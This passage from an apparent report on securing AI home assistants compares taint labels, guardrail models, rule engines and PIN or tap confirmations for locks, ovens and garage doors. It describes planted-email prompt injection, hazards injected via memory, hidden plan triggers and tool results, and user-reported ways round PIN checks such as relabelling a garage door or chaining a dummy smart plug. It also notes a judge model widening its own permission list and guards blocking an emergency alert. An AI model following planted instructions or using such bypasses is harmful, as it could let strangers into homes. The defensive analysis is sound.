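The unlocking happens later, so the assistant has to save it as a scheduled action. This raises the same problem as any automation an agent writes. Either the enforcement point checks the label when the assistant saves the action, or the hub has to store the label with the action.

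Labels can also protect private information, as in the Tether rule for motion-sensor history. However, FIDES tracks data that the agent passes along but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behavior. If the assistant turns on the porch light only when the calendar shows that the family is away, anyone in the street can work out that the house is empty. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also discusses this gap.

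### Products that use these labels

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. As Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains, a developer marks a sensitive tool with one setting:

```python
@tool(additional_properties={"accepts_untrusted": False})
async def unlock_front_door() -> dict: ...
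```

The framework then refuses to run the tool while the assistant is handling untrusted content or, if the developer has turned on approvals, asks a person to approve the action. By default it also hides untrusted content from the main model. The main weakness is that the framework treats unlabeled content as trusted. If a developer forgets to label an email tool, an instruction planted in an email could reach the lock. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should treat unlabeled content as untrusted by default instead.

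Archestra, which sells software for managing agents' tools, offers a simpler version. Its *AI Tool Guardrails* describes policies that classify each tool's results as safe or sensitive, for instance by the sender of an email. A household could set the unlocking tool to "Allow in safe context", and the software would block it once the agent had read a message from outside. Sub-agents inherit the unsafe state, which closes the route through the email agent. Archestra works with MCP tools, so it could presumably control access to Home Assistant's tools, with the same gaps as any other MCP gateway.

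Both products slow the agent down somewhat. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracking information add substantial delays, which would be more noticeable when switching on a light than during a long office task.

A home hub would have to receive the labels and act on them. The record that Home Assistant passes to its tools doesn't show whether an email influenced the call. Google doesn't say in its published accounts whether any label on outside text carries through to a device command.

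A developer could build on Home Assistant's tool annotations by treating the results of every open_world tool as untrusted. The hub counts unlabeled tools as open_world by default, so forgetting the label would be safe, unlike in Microsoft's framework. This approach would not cover a calendar that the hub has already copied from outside, or web searches that a model's provider runs on its own servers. It would also not cover an email that ChatGPT or Claude read before calling the hub through MCP, because the hub receives only the call.

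Until labels reach the hub, a household can get a cruder form of the same protection by using two assistants. One reads email and the calendar and connects to the hub through an ordinary account and the Device control address, with the locks and garage door hidden from it. The other operates the doors and reads nothing from outside. Because the hub's own assistants share one list of exposed entities, the second assistant would need another way to reach the doors, such as a small program with its own short list of commands. This works only as long as no planner can send commands to both assistants. The second assistant also can't read the calendar, so the adult has to tell it when the plumber is coming.

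## Models and rule frameworks that judge whether a request is dangerous

Labels can stop a planted email from opening the garage, but they don't show whether a command is dangerous. If an adult has the assistant turn on the oven and then leaves the house, the command can still be dangerous even though the adult is entitled to give it and no outside text is involved. General guardrail packages are meant to judge the danger directly. Their developers mostly designed them for chatbots, office agents and robots, so it's unclear how the packages would handle a request to operate a lock.

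Suppose the guest again says, "Let the delivery person in", and the assistant proposes lock.unlock on lock.front_door. A check can decide correctly only if its input shows that the guest asked, whether an adult has given the guest permission, and whether outside text influenced the call. The record that Home Assistant passes to its tools contains none of these facts.

### Where each package looks

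NeMo Guardrails is an open-source NVIDIA library that lets developers add checks, called rails, to a conversation. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five kinds. Input rails check the user's words, retrieval rails filter documents, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails check tool calls and their results, and output rails check the answer. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* lists 0.21.0 as the latest release.

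Only an execution rail helps in the front-door example. An input rail receives a harmless-looking sentence, and an output rail on the final answer receives "I've unlocked the door" when the courier may already be inside. NVIDIA notes that input and output rails are the most common, so a developer could install the library and still leave the tool call unchecked. An execution rail receives the action and the name of the door, but its script must get the speaker's identity and the adult's permission elsewhere. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes enforcing rails at an MCP gateway. In a home, that gateway has the same gaps as any other.

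Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, it takes a prompt and optionally the assistant's reply, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is unsafe, it adds codes from a list of 14 hazards, such as violent crimes. Meta released version 4, which also handles images, in April 2025, along with other protection tools that SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* describes. A request to unlock a door shows no sign of these hazards, so Llama Guard would probably classify it as safe whether it came from an adult, a guest or a burglar outside.

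*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested the previous version of Llama Guard on two sets of rules about who may do what, one for access to hospital databases and one for actions on websites. Llama Guard caught 5 of 162 forbidden database requests and 2 of 100 forbidden web actions. It raised no false alarms, but a program that allowed everything would have scored almost the same. Llama Guard filters harmful text, and the wording of these requests wasn't harmful.

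LlamaFirewall, which Meta released at the same time, has three parts, according to The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025). PromptGuard 2 checks for attempts to override the model's instructions, Agent Alignment Checks inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal, and CodeShield examines code that the agent writes. PromptGuard 2 scans both user prompts and untrusted data, according to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*. PromptGuard 2 can process at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text and scanning each part.

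This combination suits the planted email case. If an adult asks when the courier is due and the agent starts to open the garage, the alignment check can detect that the action doesn't match the question. But when the guest asks the agent to unlock the front door, the same check supports the wrong decision, because the action matches the request.

GuardAgent is a second agent that turns written safety rules into code. It reads the rules, a description of the agent it protects, the user's request and the agent's log. It then plans a check, writes a short program and runs it. For the front door, the program might be:

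```python
may_unlock = {"adult": True, "guest": False, "child": False}
requester = "guest"
print("ALLOWED" if may_unlock[requester] else "ACTION DENIED")
```

In a home, the hard part is identifying who is making the request. GuardAgent didn't have to do this in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, because every request came with the user's role or profile. With that information, GuardAgent running on GPT-4 classified 98.7% of the hospital requests and 90.0% of the web actions correctly. GPT-4 classified 97.5% and 82.5% correctly when it gave a verdict without writing code.

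AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), has people write the rules in a small language of its own. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response:

```text
rule @unlock_for_others
trigger
  unlock
check
  !requester_is_adult
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent unlocks anything, AgentSpec evaluates the condition and, if it holds, asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or run another action. Cedar can only permit or deny an action. It denies any action that no policy permits, whereas AgentSpec allows an action if no rule applies. A developer has to supply `requester_is_adult` as a Python function, which again needs a way to identify the speaker. If the function returns false for an unknown voice, the rule above asks the user whether to proceed. If the rule checked for `requester_is_guest` instead, and that function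 also returned false, the rule would not apply and the unknown speaker would be let in.

The table compares the guest's request with the planted email. Its last two columns are inferences from what each check receives, not test results.

| Check | What it receives | Guest asks for the front door | Planted email asks for the garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo execution rail | The tool call and its arguments | Depends on the developer's script | Depends on the developer's script |
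| Llama Guard 4 | The request and the reply | Probably allows it | Probably allows it |
| LlamaFirewall | Incoming text and the agent's reasoning | Probably allows it | Has a good chance of stopping it |
| GuardAgent | Written rules, the request and the agent's log | Denies it if the request identifies the guest | Denies it if a rule covers outside text and the log shows the email |
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and earlier steps | Asks, if the function can identify adults | Allows it, unless another rule covers the garage |

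### A credit card or a pizza in the microwave

Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *S³*, tested several of these approaches on an agent in a simulated household. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had 15 tools, such as "put", "pour" and "turn_on". The 675 test tasks pair each hazard with a harmless counterpart:

| Hazard | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Heat a credit card in the microwave | Heat a pizza in the microwave |
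| Pour water onto the toaster | Pour water onto the plants |
| Insert a key into a socket | Insert a phone charger into a socket |
| Pour juice onto the floor | Pour water onto the floor |

With these pairs, a guard can't score well by refusing every use of the microwave. The last pair is odd, since people slip on water too.

In the main test, each task combined a harmless job, such as moving a book to a table, with a hazard introduced at one of six points. The researchers wrote the hazard into the user's request, planted it in the agent's memory, used a hidden trigger to put it in the plan, swapped the agent's tool call for a dangerous one, changed the simulated room directly, or planted an instruction in a tool's result.

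The paper's own system, S³, uses a second agent with a separate check for each stage of the work. When this agent finds a hazard, a recovery step removes the cause and lets the harmless job continue. The comparison included LlamaFirewall (without CodeShield, since the tasks involved no code), another layered defense called SafeHarness, and AgentSpec's rules alone. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hazards that the agent being tested carried out. The second is the share of tasks in which it finished the harmless job and avoided the hazard.

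| Where the hazard enters | No guard | LlamaFirewall | SafeHarness | AgentSpec rules | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100% / 0% | 58.5% / 0.7% | 6.7% / 31.1% | 2.2% / 88.1% | 0% / 100% |
| Memory | 100% / 0% | 60.0% / 6.7% | 5.2% / 36.3% | 0% / 89.6% | 0% / 100% |
| Plan | 100% / 0% | 14.8% / 81.5% | 5.2% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 99.3% | 0% / 100% |
| Tool call | 57.8% / 42.2% | 62.2% / 0% | 2.2% / 11.1% | 2.2% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.8% |
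| Room | 95.6% / 0% | 95.6% / 0% | 91.1% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Tool result | 54.8% / 45.2% | 25.9% / 56.3% | 3.7% / 74.8% | 1.5% / 79.3% | 0% / 100% |

LlamaFirewall let through more than half of the hazards in users' requests. Xiao and colleagues explain that it checks whether the agent is following the user's request, not whether the request is safe. It did better on planted tool results, which are closer to its purpose, and cut those hazards by about half. SafeHarness stopped most hazards, almost as many as AgentSpec, but was worse overall because it often prevented the agent from finishing the harmless job.

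The near-perfect scores for S³ warrant some caution. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rule-based methods benefited from high-quality rules tailored to the benchmark's hazards and may do worse on unfamiliar ones, and S³ includes those same rules. Xiao and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and two of the three had worked on AgentSpec.

Recovery accounts for much of S³'s advantage. Without it, the system still stopped every hazard except those that began as a change in the room, but the agent safely finished at most 14.8% of tasks, whatever the hazard's entry point. In one example, the guard turns off an appliance and removes water the agent spilled on it. A home hub could turn off the appliance but not remove the water.

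Results from simulated robots may not apply to home hubs. In the simulation, the tool calls name the objects, so a guard can detect that the agent is about to heat a credit card. A hub that switches on a microwave through a smart plug usually has no information about what is inside. None of the nine kinds of task involves a lock or depends on who is making the request, and the team did not connect the agent to a real device.

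AgentSpec's own household test, from 2025, also used a simulated robot, but with older models. Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, at rates of up to 78.6%. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous cases, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them.

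Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules, with mixed results. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids, it banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. Another of its rules did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. The overall score is hard to interpret because the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped, but reports a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases stopped, so the rules could have missed either about 4% or about 29% of them.

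### Fixed rules against a model's judgment

The argument for fixed rules is that they give the same answer every time and persuasion can't change it, while the argument for a model is that it can recognize a danger nobody thought to list. AgentTrust, a system for checking an agent's computer commands, provides some evidence on both.

Yang (2026), who built it, criticizes the existing packages. Llama Guard's verdict on a command depends on the surrounding text, Yang argues, and not on whether the command can be undone. NeMo Guardrails can miss disguised commands and dangerous sequences. AgentTrust instead applies 170 rules to each command and can ask a language model for a second opinion. Yang compared several methods on 300 commands:

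| Method | Correct verdicts | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions let through | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo input rail using DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0% | 3.6 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 s |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 s |

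The very poor result for NeMo Guardrails is probably unfair. Yang adapted an input rail, which is meant for users' messages, although the library has execution rails for tool calls. The same DeepSeek model flagged 96.2% of safe actions inside the rail but only 7.5% when Yang prompted it directly. This suggests that the prompt or the setup caused most of the false alarms, although Yang denies that poor tuning was the cause.

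Yang didn't measure Llama Guard because its hosting service was unreachable from the test location. The hospital and web results from Xiang and colleagues support that part of the criticism better than Yang's own tests do.

AgentTrust's 95% also deserves caution because Yang wrote the rules, developed them on the same 300 commands used for that score, and assigned the correct answers. The rules scored 95.4% on another 630 commands, but only after Yang had added rules for some of the commands they missed. All of these commands were for computers, and by default AgentTrust allows any action that no rule or risk pattern flags, so it would probably let the assistant unlock the front door.

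The last two rows of the table, which are more useful for a home, show that adding the model cut the share of dangerous actions let through from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the share of safe actions flagged from 2.3% to 9.0%, a trade-off that is worthwhile for a lock but not for a lamp.

In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on fixed defenses, because developers can't predict every risk and existing guards work well only on the kinds of risk their designers had in mind. In their tests, GuardAgent's F1 score was 0.81 on financial tasks but 0.30 on programming and web tasks.

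EVOLVE is a system in which a model writes a new check when it meets a new danger, then stores the check for later use. In a simulated household, it correctly assessed the risk in 93.3% of 45 demonstrations. When a task would have heated a phone in the microwave, it had the agent put the phone on a table instead.

The new checks can be faulty as well. Yang and colleagues found security weaknesses in more than 20% of them on average, and in half of those GPT-4o wrote for connected devices. A separate review step removed most of the weaknesses.

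Rewording a request can also mislead a model judge. When Yang and colleagues reworded 50 risky requests to disguise them, the accuracy of one method that relies on a model's reasoning fell from 88% to 64%. A judge can also make mistakes without an attacker, as in a case Xiang and colleagues describe, where a model added a diagnosis database to the list of those a nurse could open, then approved the nurse's request for it. A fixed rule on lock.unlock doesn't depend on the wording of the request and can't add entries to its own list.

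Fixed rules should control the doors, because a home has few entrances and the household knows them in advance. A model is more useful for combinations that nobody listed, such as heating the bedroom while its window is open. AgentTrust sensibly combines the two by taking the stricter verdict, so a misled model can't open a door that the rules keep shut.

But a stricter verdict can be less safe. In the PromptShield Home tests, most model configurations blocked an emergency alert after a real fall. Emergency actions should therefore bypass the model.

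### A second opinion on every light switch

Model judges are much slower than rules. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating an AgentSpec condition for the household robot took about one millisecond. In Yang's tests, DeepSeek-V3 took about 1.3 seconds to make one judgment. If the assistant turned off five lamps and the judge checked each action separately, the checks alone would take about 6.5 seconds. Checking all five together would reduce the delay.

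GuardAgent is slower still because it writes a program for every check. Xiang and colleagues measured average times of about 10 seconds with Llama 3 70B and 37 to 45 seconds with GPT-4. Current models may be faster. If a household's rules rarely change, the model could write the program once and the household could reuse it as an ordinary rule.

Xiao and colleagues report that S³'s guard ran an average of 10 to 16 checks per task, and 25 to 37 without a filter that skips unnecessary ones. They don't report times, because these depend on the network and hardware. At 1.3 seconds each, 10 to 16 checks would add 13 to 21 seconds.

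It is harder to estimate how much text these checks would process in a home, because none of the studies involves one. On the hospital task, GuardAgent's prompts and replies came to about 770 words per check. At that rate, checking a hundred device actions a day would take 77,000 words, mostly to approve routine commands such as turning on a lamp. In Yang's simulation of long coding sessions, checking only the new text cut the volume by about 87%, but this would help less with a lamp command, which has little history to reuse.

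A cloud model that judges requests also receives a record of the household's day. If the main assistant already runs in the cloud, its provider receives much of this information anyway, but using another company's judge would share it with that company too. The judge would also receive simple commands that Home Assistant otherwise handles within the home. AgentTrust's model judge needs a paid outside service, although its rules work without one. A model on a home computer would keep the data private, but one the size of Llama 3 70B is far too large for the small computers that often run a home hub.

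AgentTrust marks an action for review when it can't reach its judge. If every command to turn a light on or off needed the judge's approval, someone would have to review each one during an internet outage.

It makes more sense to consult the model only about unclear cases. The combined version of AgentTrust in the table consults it about everything the rules don't block, which in a home would include every harmless request to switch a light on or off. Yang also piloted a version that consulted the model only when the rules produced a warning or flagged the request for review. It kept about 80% of the combined version's reduction in missed dangers, with about 30% of its increase in false alarms. A home system could use rules to allow lamp requests immediately and refuse the guest's request for the front door, and consult the model only about requests such as turning on the oven in an empty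 house.

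## Asking a person before acting

Sometimes neither the rules nor a model can determine whether an action is acceptable. A request to turn on the oven in an empty house, for example, may be a mistake, or it may be meant to have dinner ready when the family gets back. The system can then issue a confirmation challenge, which requires a spoken yes, a PIN or a tap before the action goes ahead.

### How a command becomes a question

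Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets out the messages for Google Assistant, the voice assistant that Gemini is replacing. Suppose an adult tells a Google speaker to unlock the front door:

1. Google sends the unlock command to the online service that the lock's maker runs.
2. The service leaves the door locked and replies with an error that names the kind of answer it needs:

```json
{
  "status": "ERROR",
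  "errorCode": "challengeNeeded",
  "challengeNeeded": { "type": "pinNeeded" }
}
```

3. The assistant asks for the security code, and the adult says it.
4. Google sends the whole command again with the code attached:

```json
{
  "command": "action.devices.commands.LockUnlock",
  "params": { "lock": false },
  "challenge": { "pin": "4821" }
}
```

5. The service checks the code. If it is right, the service unlocks the door and reports success. If it is wrong, the service replies with `challengeFailedPinNeeded` and the assistant asks again. After several wrong codes the service can return `tooManyFailedAttempts`, and the assistant then sends the adult to the lock's own app.

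For a less sensitive action, the service can reply with `ackNeeded`. The assistant then asks whether the user is sure, and the second command carries `"ack": true` instead of a PIN. The question can include details the user did not mention. In one of Google's examples, someone asks only to switch the air conditioner to heat, and the assistant asks whether they want it set to 28 degrees.

The device maker's service requires the confirmation, so the safeguard doesn't depend on a model recognizing that unlocking a door is risky. Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations* shows developers how to add this requirement to a washing machine, which then won't start without a spoken yes. The service can also vary the requirement, for example by skipping the question when a key fob is near the door.

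A PIN gives much better protection than a yes because the service can check it. An assistant that doesn't know a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it in five attempts. Google leaves it to the service to limit attempts, and without a limit, software that could submit codes quickly would soon find the right one. The service can't check a yes, because `"ack": true` shows only that the assistant took something as agreement. A language model could wrongly accept a yes meant for someone else in the kitchen. Google advises against relying on a yes for security devices.

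Device makers that want Google's certification have to demand a PIN for these actions:

| Device | Actions that need a PIN |
|---|---|
| Lock | Unlocking |
| Door, garage door, gate or window | Opening and closing |
| Alarm | Disarming |
| Camera | Turning on and off |
| Router or other network device | Restarting, updating and network controls |

Google requires a spoken yes only for setting the temperature of air conditioners in Japan. An assistant can therefore heat an oven in an empty house without asking anyone to confirm, unless the oven's maker adds a challenge.

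Households have sometimes had some control over this check. According to Chrome Unboxed, an earlier Google policy let device makers offer customers a way to turn it off, provided the makers warned them of the risk. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains how owners of the Homey home hub choose which devices the PIN protects.

### What Google and Amazon's newer assistants do

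Google's Gemini phone app can't complete security actions that require a PIN, such as unlocking a door. Instead, it opens or links to the Google Home app, where the person unlocks the door. Google also warns people not to rely on Gemini where someone could be hurt if a device fails to start or stop.

This is safer than a challenge, because a misled model has nothing to confirm. It is less clear which devices it covers. The version of the page that Willison (2024) quoted listed gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors as devices on which Gemini couldn't perform some actions. The current page gives unlocking a door as its example and otherwise refers to actions that require a PIN. If Gemini now relies on the device to require a PIN, it could open a garage door that never requires one.

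Documentation conflicts on whether people can lock or unlock doors by voice through Google's speakers. A page from the lock maker Nuki says they can't since the switch to Gemini, because of a limitation on actions that need a PIN, but further down it still describes Google asking for the PIN. Yale's *Integrating with Google Home* also describes a spoken PIN that opens the door, though Yale may have written it for homes that still use Google Assistant. 9to5Google reported a launch example for the new speaker assistant, Gemini for Home, that included locking the front door, which also conflicts with Nuki's statement that this no longer works.

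Google's main guide to Gemini for Home doesn't mention locks or PINs. The release notes from Google (2026), which run to June, don't list voice unlocking. According to these notes, automations can arm a security system but can't yet disarm one. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a community specialist advised ElPell to switch a watch back to Google Assistant to open a garage door. Google doesn't let a home switch back once it has moved its speakers to Gemini.

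Lock makers' instructions for Amazon's Alexa are more consistent. According to Consumer Reports, voice unlocking was off by default when Amazon introduced it, and owners had to re-enter their Amazon password, create a PIN and say the PIN every time. Instructions from Solity (2026) still require a four-digit PIN for unlocking by voice, and Tapo requires a code for unlocking by voice or through Amazon's Echo Hub. Owners create these codes in the Alexa app, so Amazon's software presumably checks them, whereas the device maker does so under Google's procedure.

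Alexa's routines, which are saved sequences of actions, may allow a door to be unlocked without a PIN. Schlage (2023) confirms that a routine can unlock a door but doesn't say whether Alexa then asks for the PIN. The alarm company SimpliSafe doesn't let customers unlock its lock by voice, though they can arm the system that way (*Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate to my Smart Lock?*).

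### A garage door disguised as an awning

In the thread *This action requires a security code, but it hasn't been set up*, a user who had just upgraded to Home Assistant 0.92.1, an old release, could no longer control locks and a garage door through Google Assistant. Someone replied that the hub now required a spoken PIN for locks, doors and garage doors, and explained where to set it. Another user soon suggested avoiding the PIN by creating template covers and exposing those instead. A template cover is a stand-in entity that passes commands to the real device, and Google cannot detect what that device is.

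Changing a device's type can also remove the PIN requirement on Alexa+, the language-model version of Amazon's assistant. In *"Alexa, Open Overhead Garage Door" w/o PIN*, a user named aruffell reports that Alexa had long opened a garage door without a PIN. Alexa began requiring one around the time Amazon moved the household to Alexa+, although aruffell had also updated other software. Changing the door's type from "garage" to "awning" removed the requirement but gave the door the wrong controls in the hub, so aruffell settled on "shutter". According to aruffell, Gemini opens the same door without a PIN.

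A challenge tied to a device's type therefore works only if the type is correct. The type can also be wrong or inconsistent when nobody is trying to avoid the PIN. Meross's *How to use Alexa voice command to control the smart garage door opener* explains that Alexa classifies Meross openers as garages in the US, the UK and Europe but as locks elsewhere. Instead of relying on device types, a household could keep its own list of entrances, like the group in the Cedar rules, and add each door by name.

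Some risky actions get through even when devices are labeled correctly. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Gemini had stopped unlocking doors from the car for a user named Joe, and another user suggested using a spare smart plug with nothing plugged into it. A rule in the lock maker's app unlocks the door whenever the plug turns on, and Gemini turns plugs on without asking for a PIN. The plug is correctly labeled as a plug, but an email with a planted instruction to turn it on would unlock the door. A policy engine inside Home Assistant wouldn't catch the unlocking, because the rule runs in the lock maker's app.

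Both users wanted to open a door from the car as they arrived home, and aruffell found saying a PIN to Alexa slow and unreliable, so neither was simply careless. A key fob in the car, as in Google's example, might have left them some protection.

### The same lock through an AI app

If the adults set a PIN in Home Assistant for their Google speaker and later connect ChatGPT through MCP, the PIN almost certainly won't apply to ChatGPT. The setting, `secure_devices_pin`, belongs to Home Assistant's Google integration, which asks for the PIN when a command arrives from Google. ChatGPT's calls enter through the hub's interface for models instead. The limits that Home Assistant documents for that interface cover accounts, tools and exposed entities, but don't include a PIN. An adult could check by standing next to the door and asking ChatGPT to unlock it.

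Some locks need their own code, which the agent can include in the unlock action. This does little to ensure that the agent asks a person before each unlock, because once someone has told it the code, it could reuse the code without asking.

That leaves the app's own approval prompt, but the hub receives the same call whether or not anyone approved it. Whoever is using the app answers the prompt, and that could be a child on a parent's laptop.

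Many apps let people turn off approval requests. Claude, for example, lets a user allow a tool once or always. "Always allow" applies to the whole tool, not to one device, so its effect depends on how much the tool can do. The 2024 intent both turned off lamps and unlocked doors, so an adult tired of approving lamp requests could have given the model permanent permission to unlock the house. If the household hides the lock from the model and exposes only the script `unlock_for_delivery`, "always allow" lets the model unlock one door between nine and five.

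A household can also move the question from the app to the hub. This script asks on an adult's phone and waits a minute for a tap:

```yaml
unlock_with_approval:
  alias: Ask an adult, then unlock the front door
  sequence:
    - action: notify.mobile_app_adult_phone
      data:
        message: "The assistant wants to unlock the front door."
        data:
          actions:
            - action: "APPROVE_FRONT_DOOR"
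              title: "Unlock"
    - wait_for_trigger:
        - trigger: event
          event_type: mobile_app_notification_action
          event_data:
            action: "APPROVE_FRONT_DOOR"
      timeout: "00:01:00"
      continue_on_timeout: false
    - action: lock.unlock
      target:
        entity_id: lock.front_door
```

If nobody taps, the script ends and the door stays locked. The same question appears whether the request came from ChatGPT, another AI app or the hub's own voice assistant, and choosing "always allow" in the app doesn't turn it off. A safer version would give each request a new name, so that a late tap on an old notification couldn't approve a later request. Like any script, this one doesn't restrain an agent that has the administrators' tools.

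### A yes, a PIN, a tap or a button

| Answer | Who can give it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes | Anyone near the microphone, or a television | The assistant heard something like a yes |
| Spoken PIN | Anyone who knows the PIN or has overheard it | Someone knows the PIN |
| Tap on a phone | Whoever is holding the unlocked phone | Someone has that phone |
| Physical button | Anyone who can reach it | Someone is standing there |

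Each time someone says a PIN aloud, people nearby can overhear it. Tedee, another lock maker, has users say the PIN digit by digit, which makes it easy for a guest in the same room to learn. Schlage recommends changing the PIN regularly. A PIN shared by the whole family also can't identify which of them opened the door, or distinguish the adults from a child who has overheard it.

Confirming with a tap on a phone is more private than confirming by voice, but only as secure as the phone. The Google Home app can require a passcode to operate a lock, but Google also offers one-tap unlocking, which stores the passcode on the phone so the owner doesn't have to type it. Tedee asks for a PIN by voice but not in its app. An adult at work can answer a request by tapping, ideally after looking at the doorbell camera. A phone can also unlock a door without the assistant. Keverenge (2026), in *Google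 Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers, and Nest camera fixes*, reports that Google's November update introduced home keys in Google Wallet.

Requiring someone to press a button inside the front door stops a planted email from getting the door opened while nobody is there. The button must be a physical one whose state the hub can read but not change, because the hub could press a virtual button itself. A press proves that a person is present, but not that an adult agreed, since the guest could also press the button. In the earlier example of the fall on the stairs, the guest couldn't reach the button but could say a PIN if the adults had shared one for emergencies.

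None of the four proves that the person understood the question. A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" gives an adult no chance to notice that the assistant has picked the garage instead of the front door. The prompt should include the door's name, the source of the request, and anything unusual. In a developer forum, jasonlowry (2024) wanted Google's assistant to warn people arming the alarm that a door was open. The solution was to return `ackNeeded`, so that the assistant mentioned the open door and asked whether to continue. This confirmation is useful because the person learns that the door is open before agreeing.

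### When people stop reading the question

People who answer the same question many times a day may start to approve it automatically. Some of the best measurements come from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and a third of Firefox's. For warnings about malware and phishing, the figures were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Browsers have changed since then, but these differences suggest that people don't ignore every warning and that the design of the question matters.

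Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, a programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble works badly when an assistant controls a door, because the door may be open before anyone has time to object.

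Neither study took place in a home. Families know their own doors better than most people understand browser warnings, so they might pay more attention. But a household that gives 20 commands a day and has to confirm them all would answer 7,300 questions a year, and nearly every correct answer would be yes. If an email planted by an attacker led the assistant to ask whether to open the garage, the adults would be used to saying yes and could wrongly approve it.

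### Which everyday actions need a question

It makes sense to ask only when a mistake could be serious or hard to reverse and the household hasn't already settled the matter with a rule or a grant. For a typical day, the division might look like this:

| Action | Confirmation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | None | Easy to reverse |
| Turn off all the lights | None | Easy to reverse |
| Dim the bedroom | None | Easy to reverse |
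| Play music | None | Easy to reverse |
| Open the bedroom blinds | None | Easy to reverse |
| Set the heating to 20 degrees | None | Within the household's limits |
| Start the vacuum | None | Little harm if wrong |
| Start the coffee machine while someone is home | None | Someone can turn it off |
| Ask whether the front door is locked | None | Changes nothing |
| Lock the front door | None | Makes the home safer |
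| Turn off the oven | None | Makes the home safer |
| Let in the expected courier | None | An adult has already granted it |
| Start the washing machine | Spoken yes | Could ruin the wrong load |
| Turn on the oven while someone is home | Spoken yes | Could start a fire |
| Arm the alarm with a window open | Spoken yes | The person may not know about the window |
| Close the garage door | Spoken yes from someone who can see it | Could hit a person or a car |
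| Unlock the front door | PIN or tap | Lets people in |
| Open the garage door | PIN or tap | Lets people in |
| Disarm the alarm | PIN or tap | Removes a protection |
| Turn off the indoor camera | PIN or tap | Removes a protection |

The assistant must ask a person before eight of the 20 actions, and for four of those it needs more than a yes. The table is looser in one place than Google's rules, which require a PIN to close a garage door. Google also suggests asking for a spoken yes before locking a door. That seems a mistake when the adult being asked is half asleep, because the door stays unlocked all night if they don't answer.

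Before turning on the oven in an empty house, the system should require an adult to approve the request with a tap on their phone, since nobody is there to approve it in person. If no one answers, the system should leave the oven off and the doors locked, and tell whoever made the request that it is still waiting for an adult. The automation that unlocks the front door when the smoke alarm sounds should run without anyone's approval.
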